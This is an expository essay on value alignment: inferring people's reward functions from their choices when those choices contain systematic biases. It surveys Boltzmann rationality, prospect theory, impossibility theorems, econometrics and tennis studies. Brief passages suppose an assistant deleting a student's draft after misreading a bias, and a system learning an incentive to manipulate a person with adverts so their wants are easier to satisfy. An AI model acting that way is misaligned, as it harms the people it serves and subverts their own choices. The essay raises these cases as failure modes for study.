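# Learning models of human decision biases for value alignment, and testing whether they generalise

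## Why inferring what people value needs a model of their mistakes

Value alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose actions serve what people want. It is hard to write down what people want as an instruction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a textbook case in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. An alternative is to have the system infer what people want from their behaviour. But people make mistakes, many of them systematic. A system that treats every choice as evidence of what the chooser values will interpret some mistakes as preferences and help people repeat them. To avoid this, it needs some model of the mistakes people make.

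The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A *reward function* describes what a person is trying to achieve by giving a number to each state of the world or each action. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the person does, or how likely each action is, in each situation. The *planner* is the process, biases included, that turns the person's reward function into a policy. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, write this as π = D(w, r), where the planner D takes a world w and a reward function r and produces the policy π.

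*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the task of inferring r from π, or from samples of it. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the task as determining "the reward function being optimized", which assumes that the person is optimising and doing it fairly well. The assumption is still standard. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday case where it fails. A film-watcher tries many genres before discovering a taste for thrillers, and a recommender that treats the early choices as settled tastes misjudges what the person likes. The system is also not supposed to adopt the reward function it infers as its own. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark, a robot that learns from someone's mornings that they want coffee should bring them coffee, not want coffee itself.

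A *bias* is a systematic departure of choices from what would best serve the person's own reward function. Unlike random error, it does not average out as an observer collects more data. A shopper who misreads price tags at random overpays on some days and passes up bargains on others, so the mistakes cancel out over enough receipts. But if a shopper always forgets the delivery charge, more receipts will make an observer who doesn't account for the forgetting more confident that the shopper is happy to pay for delivery.

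### Errors as noise

Most IRL methods do allow for some error. The usual allowance is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The *rationality coefficient* β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, the person is exp(β × gap) times as likely to pick the better one as the worse one, where the gap is the difference between their Q values. If β is 0.2 per dollar and the gap is $5, the odds are e to 1, so the person picks the better option about 73% of the time. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows the probability of picking the better one approaches 1.

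*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several advantages of the formula. A single number, β, covers the whole range from random to optimal behaviour. The formula follows from a maximum-entropy argument, which means it is the distribution that assumes the least beyond certain facts about the observed behaviour. It also extends from actions to other evidence, such as direct comparisons between options. This extension matters commercially because developers who train language models on human comparisons of answers typically use the same form. They also typically hold β fixed. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object that this treats every departure from the annotator's real preference as uniform noise.

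The formula cannot represent an error that always runs in one direction. For any β from zero upwards, exp(β × gap) is at least 1, so the better of two options always gets at least half the probability. Suppose a person picks the worse option nine times in ten. An algorithm that fits the formula to those choices can only adjust the reward function to explain them, so it will assign a higher reward to the option the person chose by mistake. Estimating β from the person's behaviour does not fix this. In simulations with an optimism bias, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a fitted β did about as well as one left at 1, and the losses grew with the strength of the bias.

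Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several short nights. A human observer would recognise the planning fallacy and infer that the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. A model that treats mistakes as random noise gives no reason to prefer this explanation to the opposite one, in which the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias is no safer. An observer who thought the student overvalued short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on this could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

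Boltzmann rationality also treats each error as independent of the last. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter whose best route to work is B but who has taken route A four days running. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality and knows that the commuter wants a short trip will therefore still confidently predict B for day five. An observer who doesn't know what the commuter wants will probably conclude that something about route A is attractive.

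### One choice, two explanations

A person is offered a choice between $45 for certain and a 50% chance of $100, and takes the $45. The gamble pays $50 on average, so if they care only about dollars, they have chosen the worse option.

The value explanation is that this person may not care about dollars in that way. Suppose the utility of x dollars to them is x^0.8, so that each further dollar matters a little less than the one before. Then $45 has utility 21.0. The $100 prize has utility 39.8, so an even chance of winning it has expected utility 19.9. The sure $45 is therefore the better choice for this person, and taking it is not a mistake.

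The bias explanation leaves utility linear, a dollar being a dollar, and puts the fault in the handling of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted the following weighting function to the choices of 25 graduate students as part of prospect theory, their descriptive account of choice under risk:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The median γ for gains was 0.61. At that value, a person treats a 50% chance as if it were about 42%. The gamble therefore seems worth $42, and $45 looks like the better deal, even though the gamble is better by the person's own standards.

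An assistant choosing on the person's behalf should take the $45 if the value explanation is right, but correct the error and take the gamble if the bias explanation is right. If it takes the $45 for someone who misjudges probabilities, that person loses $5 on average each time. If it takes the gamble for someone who dislikes risk, it overrides a preference they expressed correctly and gives them something worth about $42 to them instead of $45.

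Collecting more choices of this kind would not distinguish the two explanations. A person with the curved utility and a person with the distorted probabilities would both value an even chance of any prize at about 42% of the prize. This example uses convenient numbers, but the ambiguity is general. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note that many pairs of reward function and planner generate the same behaviour, so anyone who infers the reward must assume something about the planner. An impossibility proof from 2018 shows that even unlimited data would not remove this need.

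### What a different gamble adds

The two explanations give the same predictions for every even-chance bet, but opposite predictions when the same person chooses between $10 for certain and a 5% chance of $100. Under the value explanation, $10 has a utility of 6.3 and the gamble 2.0, so the person takes the $10. Under the bias explanation, the person treats the 5% chance as about 13%, so the gamble feels worth about $13 and the person takes it.

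The table shows the sure sum that is worth as much as a chance of $100 under each explanation, rounded to the dollar. It also shows the median sums that Tversky and Kahneman derived from their participants' choices.

| Chance of $100 | Value explanation (utility x^0.8) | Bias explanation (γ = 0.61) | Observed median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 | $13 | $14 |
| 25% | $18 | $29 | $25 |
| 50% | $42 | $42 | $36 |
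| 75% | $70 | $57 | $52 |
| 95% | $94 | $79 | $78 |

Probability weighting comes much closer at both ends. This support is weaker than it looks because the 0.61 came from the same participants, and because Tversky and Kahneman's full model also makes the utility of money slightly curved, with a median exponent of 0.88. They trust the weighting function only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and warn that people may greatly overweight chances nearer to zero or ignore them altogether. A forecast for a one-in-a-thousand chance would therefore be a guess under either explanation.

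A researcher who fitted the curved utility to even-chance gambles and tested it on held-out gambles of the same kind would find nothing wrong. Only an *out-of-distribution test*, which uses people, problems or settings that differ systematically from those used for fitting, could expose the fault. Ho and Griffiths (2021) argue in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that a model of human decisions should be both accurate and generalisable, but that in their field improving one has tended to weaken the other. Expected utility theory applies to any new situation but misdescribes people, while the catalogue of heuristics and biases describes people well in particular situations but gives little guidance about which bias will dominate in a new one.

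The explanations predict different choices for the $10 offer but imply the same action for an assistant. The 5% gamble pays only $5 on average, so an assistant that corrects the bias takes the $10, as does one that respects the dislike of risk. With the $45 offer, the explanations predict the same choice but imply different actions. A *prediction test*, which checks forecasts of choices, therefore can't stand in for a *value test*, which checks whether acting on the inferred reward serves the true one. When Kim and colleagues replaced the usual assumption of unlimited foresight with a planner whose foresight varies from moment to moment, the share of actions predicted correctly on unseen episodes rose from 55% to 65% in a road-crossing game and from 63% to 72% in a driving game. However, the reward function they inferred remained consistent with the one from the standard method.

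Even if probability weighting clearly predicted choices best at 5%, that would not show the weighting is a mistake, because someone might simply like long shots. Calling it an error is a *normative assumption*, a claim about what counts as a value or a mistake that cannot be tested by observing behaviour alone. Economists currently disagree about this one. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, found apparent probability weighting when people valued riskless payments laid out to resemble lotteries, which suggests confusion more than taste. A re-analysis, *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, traced the result to the 75% of participants who had failed comprehension questions. The rest mostly valued the riskless payments correctly and still treated real lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

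The dislike of risk in the $45 choice may not reflect a value either. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three ways of detecting poor choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 people. The first, looking for misunderstandings of the options, gave no reason to call risk aversion over small stakes a mistake. The second, looking for the same pattern in riskless tasks, where it is plainly an error, did give one. The third, asking people how confident they were, suggested that the mistake is *not* being risk averse. When the researchers excluded participants who had misread the riskless tasks, most of the resemblance between choices in the risky and riskless tasks disappeared, which fits the re-analysis of Oprea's data. This weakens one argument for calling these habits mistakes, but it doesn't show that they are preferences, because the check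 for misunderstandings also missed many objectively poor choices.

### New problems, or new answers to the same problems

The $10 offer changed the decision problem but not the way the person chooses. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs while the rule connecting inputs to answers stays the same. Its example is a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs and must then sort cartoons. For models of choice, the inputs are decision problems and the answers are what people choose. A model can fail badly on new problems even though people still follow the same rule, because the old problems never involved the part of the rule that matters for the new ones.

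The other possibility, concept shift, is that people answer the same problems differently. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found evidence of this in two large collections of choices between gambles, one from university laboratories in Israel and one from paid online workers. A neural network fitted to the laboratory choices had about five times as much error on the online choices as on new laboratory choices. The online choices were split closer to fifty-fifty, even where one gamble was plainly better. A systematic difference of this sort between datasets is called a *dataset bias*, and a model fitted to one dataset will learn it as if it were a general feature of how people choose.

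Covariate shift and concept shift need different remedies. For covariate shift, a researcher can pose a wider range of problems to the same people, or find a model whose form stays accurate further outside the original range. Neither helps with concept shift unless the researcher also has data from the new group or an account of how it differs. The two shifts often occur together, and then it may be impossible to tell how much of a model's failure is due to each. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined when the new problems fall outside the range of the old ones, because there are no old answers to compare with the new ones. Their substitute compares answers on neighbouring problems. Thomas and colleagues faced a similar problem because their datasets had few gambles in common, so they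 fitted one network to each dataset and compared the two networks' predictions on identical gambles.

The assumption that some online participants guessed, and that the rest chose as laboratory participants do but with extra noise, can account for more than half of the discrepancy. If so, the online participants wanted much the same things as the students in the laboratory but were less attentive. An assistant that took their answers at face value would then wrongly infer that they hardly cared which gamble they got.

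## Why choices alone cannot separate biases from values

Attributing the online participants' choices to inattention already assumes something about their planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no record of behaviour, however long, can settle such questions by itself.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

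Their argument assumes the observer knows how each action changes the state of the world and knows the person's complete policy, including what the person would do in states that have never come up. Further watching would therefore teach the observer nothing. The observer's only remaining task is to split the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if the planner turns that reward function into that policy, written p(R) = π.

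The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. One such planner returns that policy whatever reward function it receives, which proves the theorem. For example, the shopper who always forgets the delivery charge may want to save money and have a poor memory for charges, or may want to be as poor as possible and have a planner that produces the same purchases. Someone who knew the policy perfectly still could not rule out either explanation, or any other reward function.

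An assistant that acts on a wrong guess can do a lot of damage. Define the regret of a policy as the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward that this one earns. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound from earlier work on corrupted reward signals:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. Suppose the assistant makes a single choice between two buttons, each worth something between −1 and 1. The worst possible mistake is to press a button worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which gives a regret of 2. An assistant that settles on either button risks that full regret. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected regret is at most 1, which is half of the worst possible. So the assistant minimises its worst-case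 expected regret here by ignoring the person and tossing the coin.

This is a worst case over all reward functions, and most of them are absurd, such as one that rewards the shopper for being poor. A natural reply is that the observer should prefer plausible explanations, usually by treating simpler ones as more plausible.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

The first theorem resembles the No Free Lunch theorems in machine learning, which usually cause few problems. Endless patterns fit any set of data, but a learner that prefers simple ones does well enough. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They construct three pairs that no one would accept as an account of a person, and show that these are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

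- The indifferent planner with zero reward. The shopper wants nothing, and would buy the same things whatever they wanted.
- The greedy planner with a reward for whatever is done. The reward function pays 1 for the action the person actually takes in each state and 0 for any other, and the planner grabs the highest immediate reward. The shopper wants to pay for delivery on exactly the occasions when they do.
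- The negative of the greedy pair. The reward function charges 1 for each action the person actually takes, and the planner always picks the worst action available. The shopper hates every one of these purchases and unerringly makes it.

All three predict the shopper's choices perfectly. An assistant that acted on the first could do anything. One that acted on the second would copy the shopper, including paying the delivery charges, and one that acted on the third would do anything except what the shopper does.

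In every compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each of these three pairs consists of that program plus a few instructions, such as a loop that goes through the actions and keeps the best one, so all three are close to the minimum length.

Another pair fits the same behaviour without relying on a degenerate planner. Its reward function is the true one with the sign reversed, and its planner reverses the sign back before planning. The behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer. So even if a learner had ruled out the three degenerate pairs and found the true one, simplicity would give it little reason to prefer that pair to one with the opposite values.

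The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the argument needs an assumption about the language. One could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every rival takes pages. Moving between two languages changes lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few operations have short programs: applying a planner to a reward function, reversing signs, and repackaging a policy as a planner or as a reward function. They leave the exact threshold to intuition, and which languages are reasonable in general is an old open problem. The restriction still seems mild, since ordinary programming languages meet it easily. A language that gave the true pair a short program would need to have human psychology built in, so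 its designer would already have supplied the missing assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include the sizes of such effects and how they differ between individuals. They offer this claim about length as a conjecture, and it is the least secure step in the argument, but the main conclusion does not depend on it. Even if the true pair were as short as the degenerate ones, simplicity could not identify it, because the pair with the opposite values would be equally short.

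Other measures of simplicity do little better. Penalising running time counts against the greedy pair, which must run the policy once for every available action, but not against the indifferent pair. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent pair, and limiting only the planner's favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would allow hybrids that are indifferent in some states and greedy in the others.

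### Why watching more environments does not help

In ordinary IRL, more varied data does help. Two reward functions may differ only in situations the observer has not seen, and watching a person who acts optimally in enough different environments will distinguish them. This works because the observer knows the planner, so each new environment tests only the reward function.

When the planner is unknown, new environments test the planner and reward only in combination. All the environments can be treated as one large environment in which the person has a single policy, and the observer can construct the same three degenerate pairs from that policy as before. The 5% gamble in the earlier example could separate curved utility from distorted probabilities only because each explanation was already a fixed formula. If the planner could change from one gamble to the next, either explanation would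 have fitted the choices.

The probability of a policy given a reward function is an average over planners, weighted by how probable each planner is. An observer cannot calculate it without first assuming those weights. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra premise.

### Assuming that people are close to optimal

The most common extra premise is that people choose nearly as well as they can. It excludes the indifferent planner and the reversed one, and some algorithms that learn a planner from data start from it. But as with Boltzmann rationality, systematic errors then appear in the results as values. Even where the premise is true, it leaves much undecided, as economists found when they worked on the same problem.

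*Dynamic discrete choice* is a branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey it alongside IRL in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The field's standard model has the same formula as Boltzmann rationality, but it assumes that people always choose what is best for them, given passing circumstances that they can see and the researcher cannot. Economists who use it therefore attribute the apparent randomness in people's choices to unobserved preferences, whereas many IRL researchers treat it as error.

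The researcher wants to recover three things: the reward function, the discount factor (how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one) and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to. Someone who puts nothing into a pension may care little for comfort in old age, may discount the future heavily, or may expect the fund to collapse. The choices reveal much less than this. With the noise scaled to 1,

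log [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

so the behaviour fixes only differences between Q values. With ten states and three actions, the choice probabilities contain 20 independent numbers. The rewards alone are 30 numbers, and beliefs about where each action leads add another 270. As Rawat and Rust point out, a researcher can always set the reward of an action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This fits the behaviour perfectly and makes it optimal, but in general it is not the true reward function. It is the greedy pair again, in statistical dress.

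Even when the discount factor and the beliefs are known, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential", however rich the data, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Suppose a commuter's reward function includes a bonus for each turn that leads to a certain bridge, and an equal penalty, adjusted for discounting, for leaving the bridge. The two cancel on every trip, so this commuter drives exactly like one whose reward function lacks both terms. The two reward functions therefore give the same forecasts for the existing road network, but they predict different routes if roadworks send the same turn somewhere else, because the bonus then applies without the penalty.

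Economists deal with all this by adding assumptions, and they are unusually explicit about which ones.

| Assumption | What it provides | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| People's beliefs match the true probabilities ("rational expectations") | The researcher can estimate beliefs from what actually happened | People who were misinformed seem to want what they got |
| The discount factor is known | Impatience no longer competes with the reward function as an explanation | Unmodelled impatience looks like indifference to the outcome |
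| The reward function has a known form with few parameters | There are fewer unknowns than choice probabilities | Whatever the form leaves out distorts the rest |
| In every state, the reward of one action is known | With beliefs and discounting known, the other rewards follow exactly | The rewards are wrong although the model fits perfectly |
| The same person acts in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics | With beliefs and discounting known, the reward function follows up to a constant | If the planner changes too, the comparison misleads |

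In a study of people reading serialised fiction, for instance, the researchers supplied the known reward by setting the value of giving up on the series to zero. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because a model can fit the choices perfectly even when the assumption is wrong. The last row is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, since a second environment helps here only because the researcher has already assumed how people plan.

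### Watching tasks whose reward is known

An observer can learn about the planner by watching a task where the reward is obvious, instead of assuming a particular planner in order to learn the reward function. Some algorithms for learning biases do this with simulated people. Rawat and Rust's example from real data is professional tennis, where it is reasonable to suppose the server wants to win the game.

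*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studies how leading players such as Federer, Nadal and Djokovic choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. The best choice depends on how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the rally if it does. The researchers estimated the actual chances from match records. They also worked out what a server would have to believe the chances were for his choices to make sense, and compared the two.

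Anderson and colleagues calculate that the best strategy would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83% to 93.7%, as long as the receiver did not adapt. Tennis scoring magnifies small errors. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games. Anderson and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to wrong beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses. Given those beliefs, the servers chose close to optimally.

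This result depends on assumptions besides the known reward. One is how far ahead the server plans, which affects the inferred beliefs. The researchers tried planning to the end of the serve, the point and the whole game. A server who planned the whole game would have to be oddly pessimistic to play as these players did. For Agassi serving to Sampras, the inferred beliefs implied that he would win 71.5% of his service games, but he actually won 87.4%. Of ten server-receiver pairings, planning to the end of the point fitted best in four, planning one serve at a time in three, and planning the whole game in one. A purely descriptive model fitted best in the other two. The result also depends on letting recent serves influence the next one. Without this "muscle memory", the researchers could reject, in only two of the ten pairings, the hypothesis that all serve directions were equally likely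 to win the point. Earlier work with nearly 500,000 serves had found the chances equal.

Tennis players may also want more than to win. *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition* (Dupuy, 2026) uses records from the same public charting project to study how much risk players take when they serve. Most serve more cautiously than they would if they only wanted to win points, especially on the second serve. Klaassen and Magnus (2009) interpreted such departures from the best strategy as inefficiency. Dupuy assumes that players are perfect maximisers, so the caution must reflect a taste, and he proposes a taste for winning points in rallies. On this assumption, 79% of 151 players have that taste, although the estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero for only about half of the 151. Without it, a player's chance of winning a match would rise by 2.4 percentage points, and expected prize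 money at a Grand Slam tournament would rise by about $33,000.

Dupuy supports the assumption with players' remarks about enjoyment, and with the fact that top players spend about 90% of their training on baseline rallies, even though servers win about 45% of their points on serves that never come back. But a player who underrated the serve would train the same way. If a coach accepts Dupuy's explanation, they should leave the cautious second serve alone, but if they accept the older one, they should tell the player to take more risks. How players serve can't show which explanation is right.

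### Using people's judgements of each other

People regularly judge that someone else has made a mistake, and often agree about it, even though the impossibility result applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone, and they suggest that an AI system could use these. Even a modest assumption helps. If nearly everyone regards forgetting a delivery charge as a mistake, that rules out the greedy pair, under which the shopper never makes one.

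This agreement is patchy, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment on the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices contradict expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The order of questions can also affect what people report about their own values. A system that relied on such judgements would partly reflect the judges' culture and how the questions were put to them. People are also partly blind to their own biases, which limits what they can report about their own mistakes.

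Evidence about how someone reached a decision could add to these judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that she will lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Reading her decision procedure would show whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. With a real person, though, a researcher would first have to work out which brain signals represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that is itself a hard problem.

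### Intervening instead of only watching

An AI system that interacts with someone can also change the situation and see how they respond. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved results about when this reveals a bias. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and updates its beliefs about those rates after every outcome. On each turn, the user draws a possible success rate for each option from these beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. The system sees the choices but not the outcomes.

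The first kind of bias is static. The user recognises a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate μ then seems to succeed at a rate of uμ + v(1 − μ). With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, an option that works 90% of the time seems to work 35% of the time, and one that works 10% of the time seems to work 75% of the time. The user drifts towards the bad option and behaves exactly like an unbiased user for whom that option is good. The theorem is that the two users produce identical distributions of choices over any length of time, so no method that uses only choices can tell them apart better than guessing. In simulations, trained classifiers were right half the time. An observer who also saw the outcomes could tell the users apart. The tennis researchers had this advantage because they had match records.

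The second kind is confirmation bias, in which the user registers every success correctly but reinterprets failures as successes, and does so more often the more confident they already are. Such a user can get stuck on an inferior option permanently. In one simulation with 1,000 rounds, the biased user's losses were 17 times those of an unbiased one. The system can expose this bias by making the user's favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives the option up, while a biased user explains the failures away and sticks with it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of forced failures identifies the bias to any desired accuracy, provided the user starts out confident enough in the option. In their simulations, 16 rounds separated the two users almost completely, or 27 if the system could not dictate the user's choices. The guaranteed limit was 260 rounds.

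These proofs concern different biases, so they do not show that intervention works where observation fails. They establish that observation fails for the static bias and that intervention works for confirmation bias. Whether observation alone could detect confirmation bias is still open. For a static bias with v = 0, forced failures are useless because biased and unbiased users both register them as failures. Which interventions would work for other static biases is also open. The theorems therefore do not establish that robust alignment "requires actively intervening".

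Intervention does not get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem either, because a person's response to an intervention is more behaviour, which an indifferent planner can reproduce. The forced failures are informative because the system allows for only two types of user. It would classify someone as biased if they stuck with a failing option out of habit or because they suspected that the failures were staged. Biechy and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only within the assumed types, and they have not tested the method on people. They also consider 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, and say that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They would confine such tests to low-stakes settings where people have consented and the evidence against their beliefs is genuine.

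A system's own actions can also make a person's choices harder to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows someone a manipulative advert, sees them buy the product and infers that they like it. One compatible pair describes a rational person who wants the product whenever the advert is on. Another describes a person whose wants never changed but whose choices were overridden by the advert. If the system gives even a small probability to the first pair, it may have an incentive to manipulate the person, because it can steer them towards wants that are very easy to satisfy.

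## Fitting biases that are named in advance

One way to supply the missing assumption is to write down a list of errors that people might make and let the data choose among them. The researcher picks a family of planners that differ in a few numbers, such as how steeply a person discounts the future, and infers those numbers together with the reward function. Bayes' rule gives the form:

P(R, θ | choices) ∝ P(choices | R, θ) × P(R) × P(θ)

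R is the reward function and θ is the set of bias parameters. The priors, P(R) and P(θ), are how plausible each reward function and each bias is before the observer sees any choices. The likelihood, P(choices | R, θ), is the probability that someone with that reward function and that bias would choose as this person did. The observer computes it by running the planner with bias θ on R to get the probability of each choice. Multiplying the priors by the likelihood and summing over all values of θ gives the relative plausibility of each reward function, allowing for uncertainty about the bias.

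This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the family excludes the indifferent and reversed planners, and the priors determine much of what the choices leave undetermined.

### A lapse mistaken for a preference

A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the strength of the discounting. Exponential discounting uses the weight γ^t instead, and is the only form of discounting under which people never change their minds merely because time has passed. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference with a gym. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and exercise brings benefits worth 30 one step later.

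With k = 1, the plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at first, which is more than the 0 from going home. After buying, exercise is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is now better. A *naive* planner doesn't foresee this change of mind and buys the membership but goes home, while a *sophisticated* planner foresees it and never buys. Without discounting, the full plan is worth 13.

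Suppose an observer sees someone buy a membership and go home. The observer knows both costs and wants to know whether the person values the benefits at 30 or 10. The table gives the probability of this behaviour if the person follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, using the values each planner computes.

| Assumed planner | Benefits worth 30 | Benefits worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 0.0000008 | 0.27 |
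| Naive hyperbolic discounting | 0.53 | 0.27 |

An observer who ignores discounting concludes that the person cares little about fitness, at odds of more than 300,000 to 1. An assistant might then cancel the membership of someone who would gain 13 by using it. An observer who knows that the person is a naive hyperbolic discounter favours the opposite conclusion by 2 to 1, because someone who gained little from exercise would probably not have bought the membership. If all four combinations in the table start out equally likely, the probability that the benefits are worth 30 is still 50% after one lapse and rises to 80% after three.

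This result depended largely on knowing the costs. A naive hyperbolic discounter who enjoys buying memberships (+1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it makes both choices with exactly the same probabilities as the person whose benefits are worth 30. But the best plan for this discounter is to buy the membership and not exercise.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. In nearly any environment where episodes have a limited length, every reward function has a counterpart that would lead a hyperbolic discounter to behave in the same way. Yet the two have different best policies under exponential discounting, except possibly at one discount rate. This holds even if the observer has unlimited data and knows exactly how the person discounts. Which of the two is correct can therefore affect what an assistant should do even in the situation it has observed, whereas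 in the earlier example of the commuter's bridge it mattered only after the roads changed.

Treating the undiscounted total as what the person values is also a normative assumption. It gives priority to the preference they had when they planned to go to the gym over their wish to go home once they reach the door.

### Temptation and false beliefs together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) combines discounting and false beliefs in one model. The model describes a person by the utility of each outcome, their beliefs about the world, their type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), their discount rate k and their level of random noise. Evans and colleagues gave every value within a fixed range the same prior probability, then calculated the posterior for every combination of values on a grid.

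The model's test cases were short walks across a map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each restaurant gives utility at two times, on arrival and one step later, so donuts can be tempting when the store is close even if the cafe is better overall.

In one scenario, a walker takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. Someone who simply wanted donuts would have gone to the store's other branch, which was closer to the start. The model infers that the walker is either very erratic or naive. A naive walker would prefer the cafe, but not strongly enough to resist the donuts. In another scenario, the walker reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut store, which suggests a sophisticated planner. But if the noodle shop on that route is closed, the walker may have been heading there without knowing it was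 closed.

In one example, the same person takes three walks, two ending at the donut store and one at the cafe. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe. A version without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and can explain the cafe visit only as noise.

Evans and colleagues drew these walks themselves, so they had no real walker's preferences to check the model against and compared it with human judges instead. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had twice gone straight to the cafe before, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. Their three leading explanations for each walk were the same as the model's, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above time inconsistency in both.

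For the three walks, 54% of 50 judges, barely more than half, thought the person preferred the cafe. The model's 0.59 is close, but it represents one observer's confidence, not the share of people who hold an opinion, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Agreement with judges also shows only that the model's assumptions about mistakes match theirs. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard as a priority for future work. They did not test whether a discount rate inferred from some walks predicted new ones.

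### What people fail to notice

People also make mistakes because they plan with a simplified picture of the world. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who prefers a bakery in a courtyard but buys coffee from a fast-food chain because they don't realise they can reach the bakery through an unlocked building. The paper's method infers the reward function and the simplified picture jointly.

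They tested it on simulated walkers in mazes with easily missed shortcuts. One walker preferred a pink goal but overlooked the shortcuts, so it could reach that goal in only one of three mazes. Standard IRL confidently inferred that the walker preferred the yellow goal, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. Of 100 human judges, 70% got this case right, compared with at least 98% in three easier cases. The judges' answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with standard IRL's, although each correlation rests on only four cases. The instructions had told the judges that walkers might overlook shortcuts and would otherwise always go to their preferred goal, so the judges, like the joint method, had been given the right family in advance. Rane and colleagues accept that such a hand-coded family would be inadequate in real settings.

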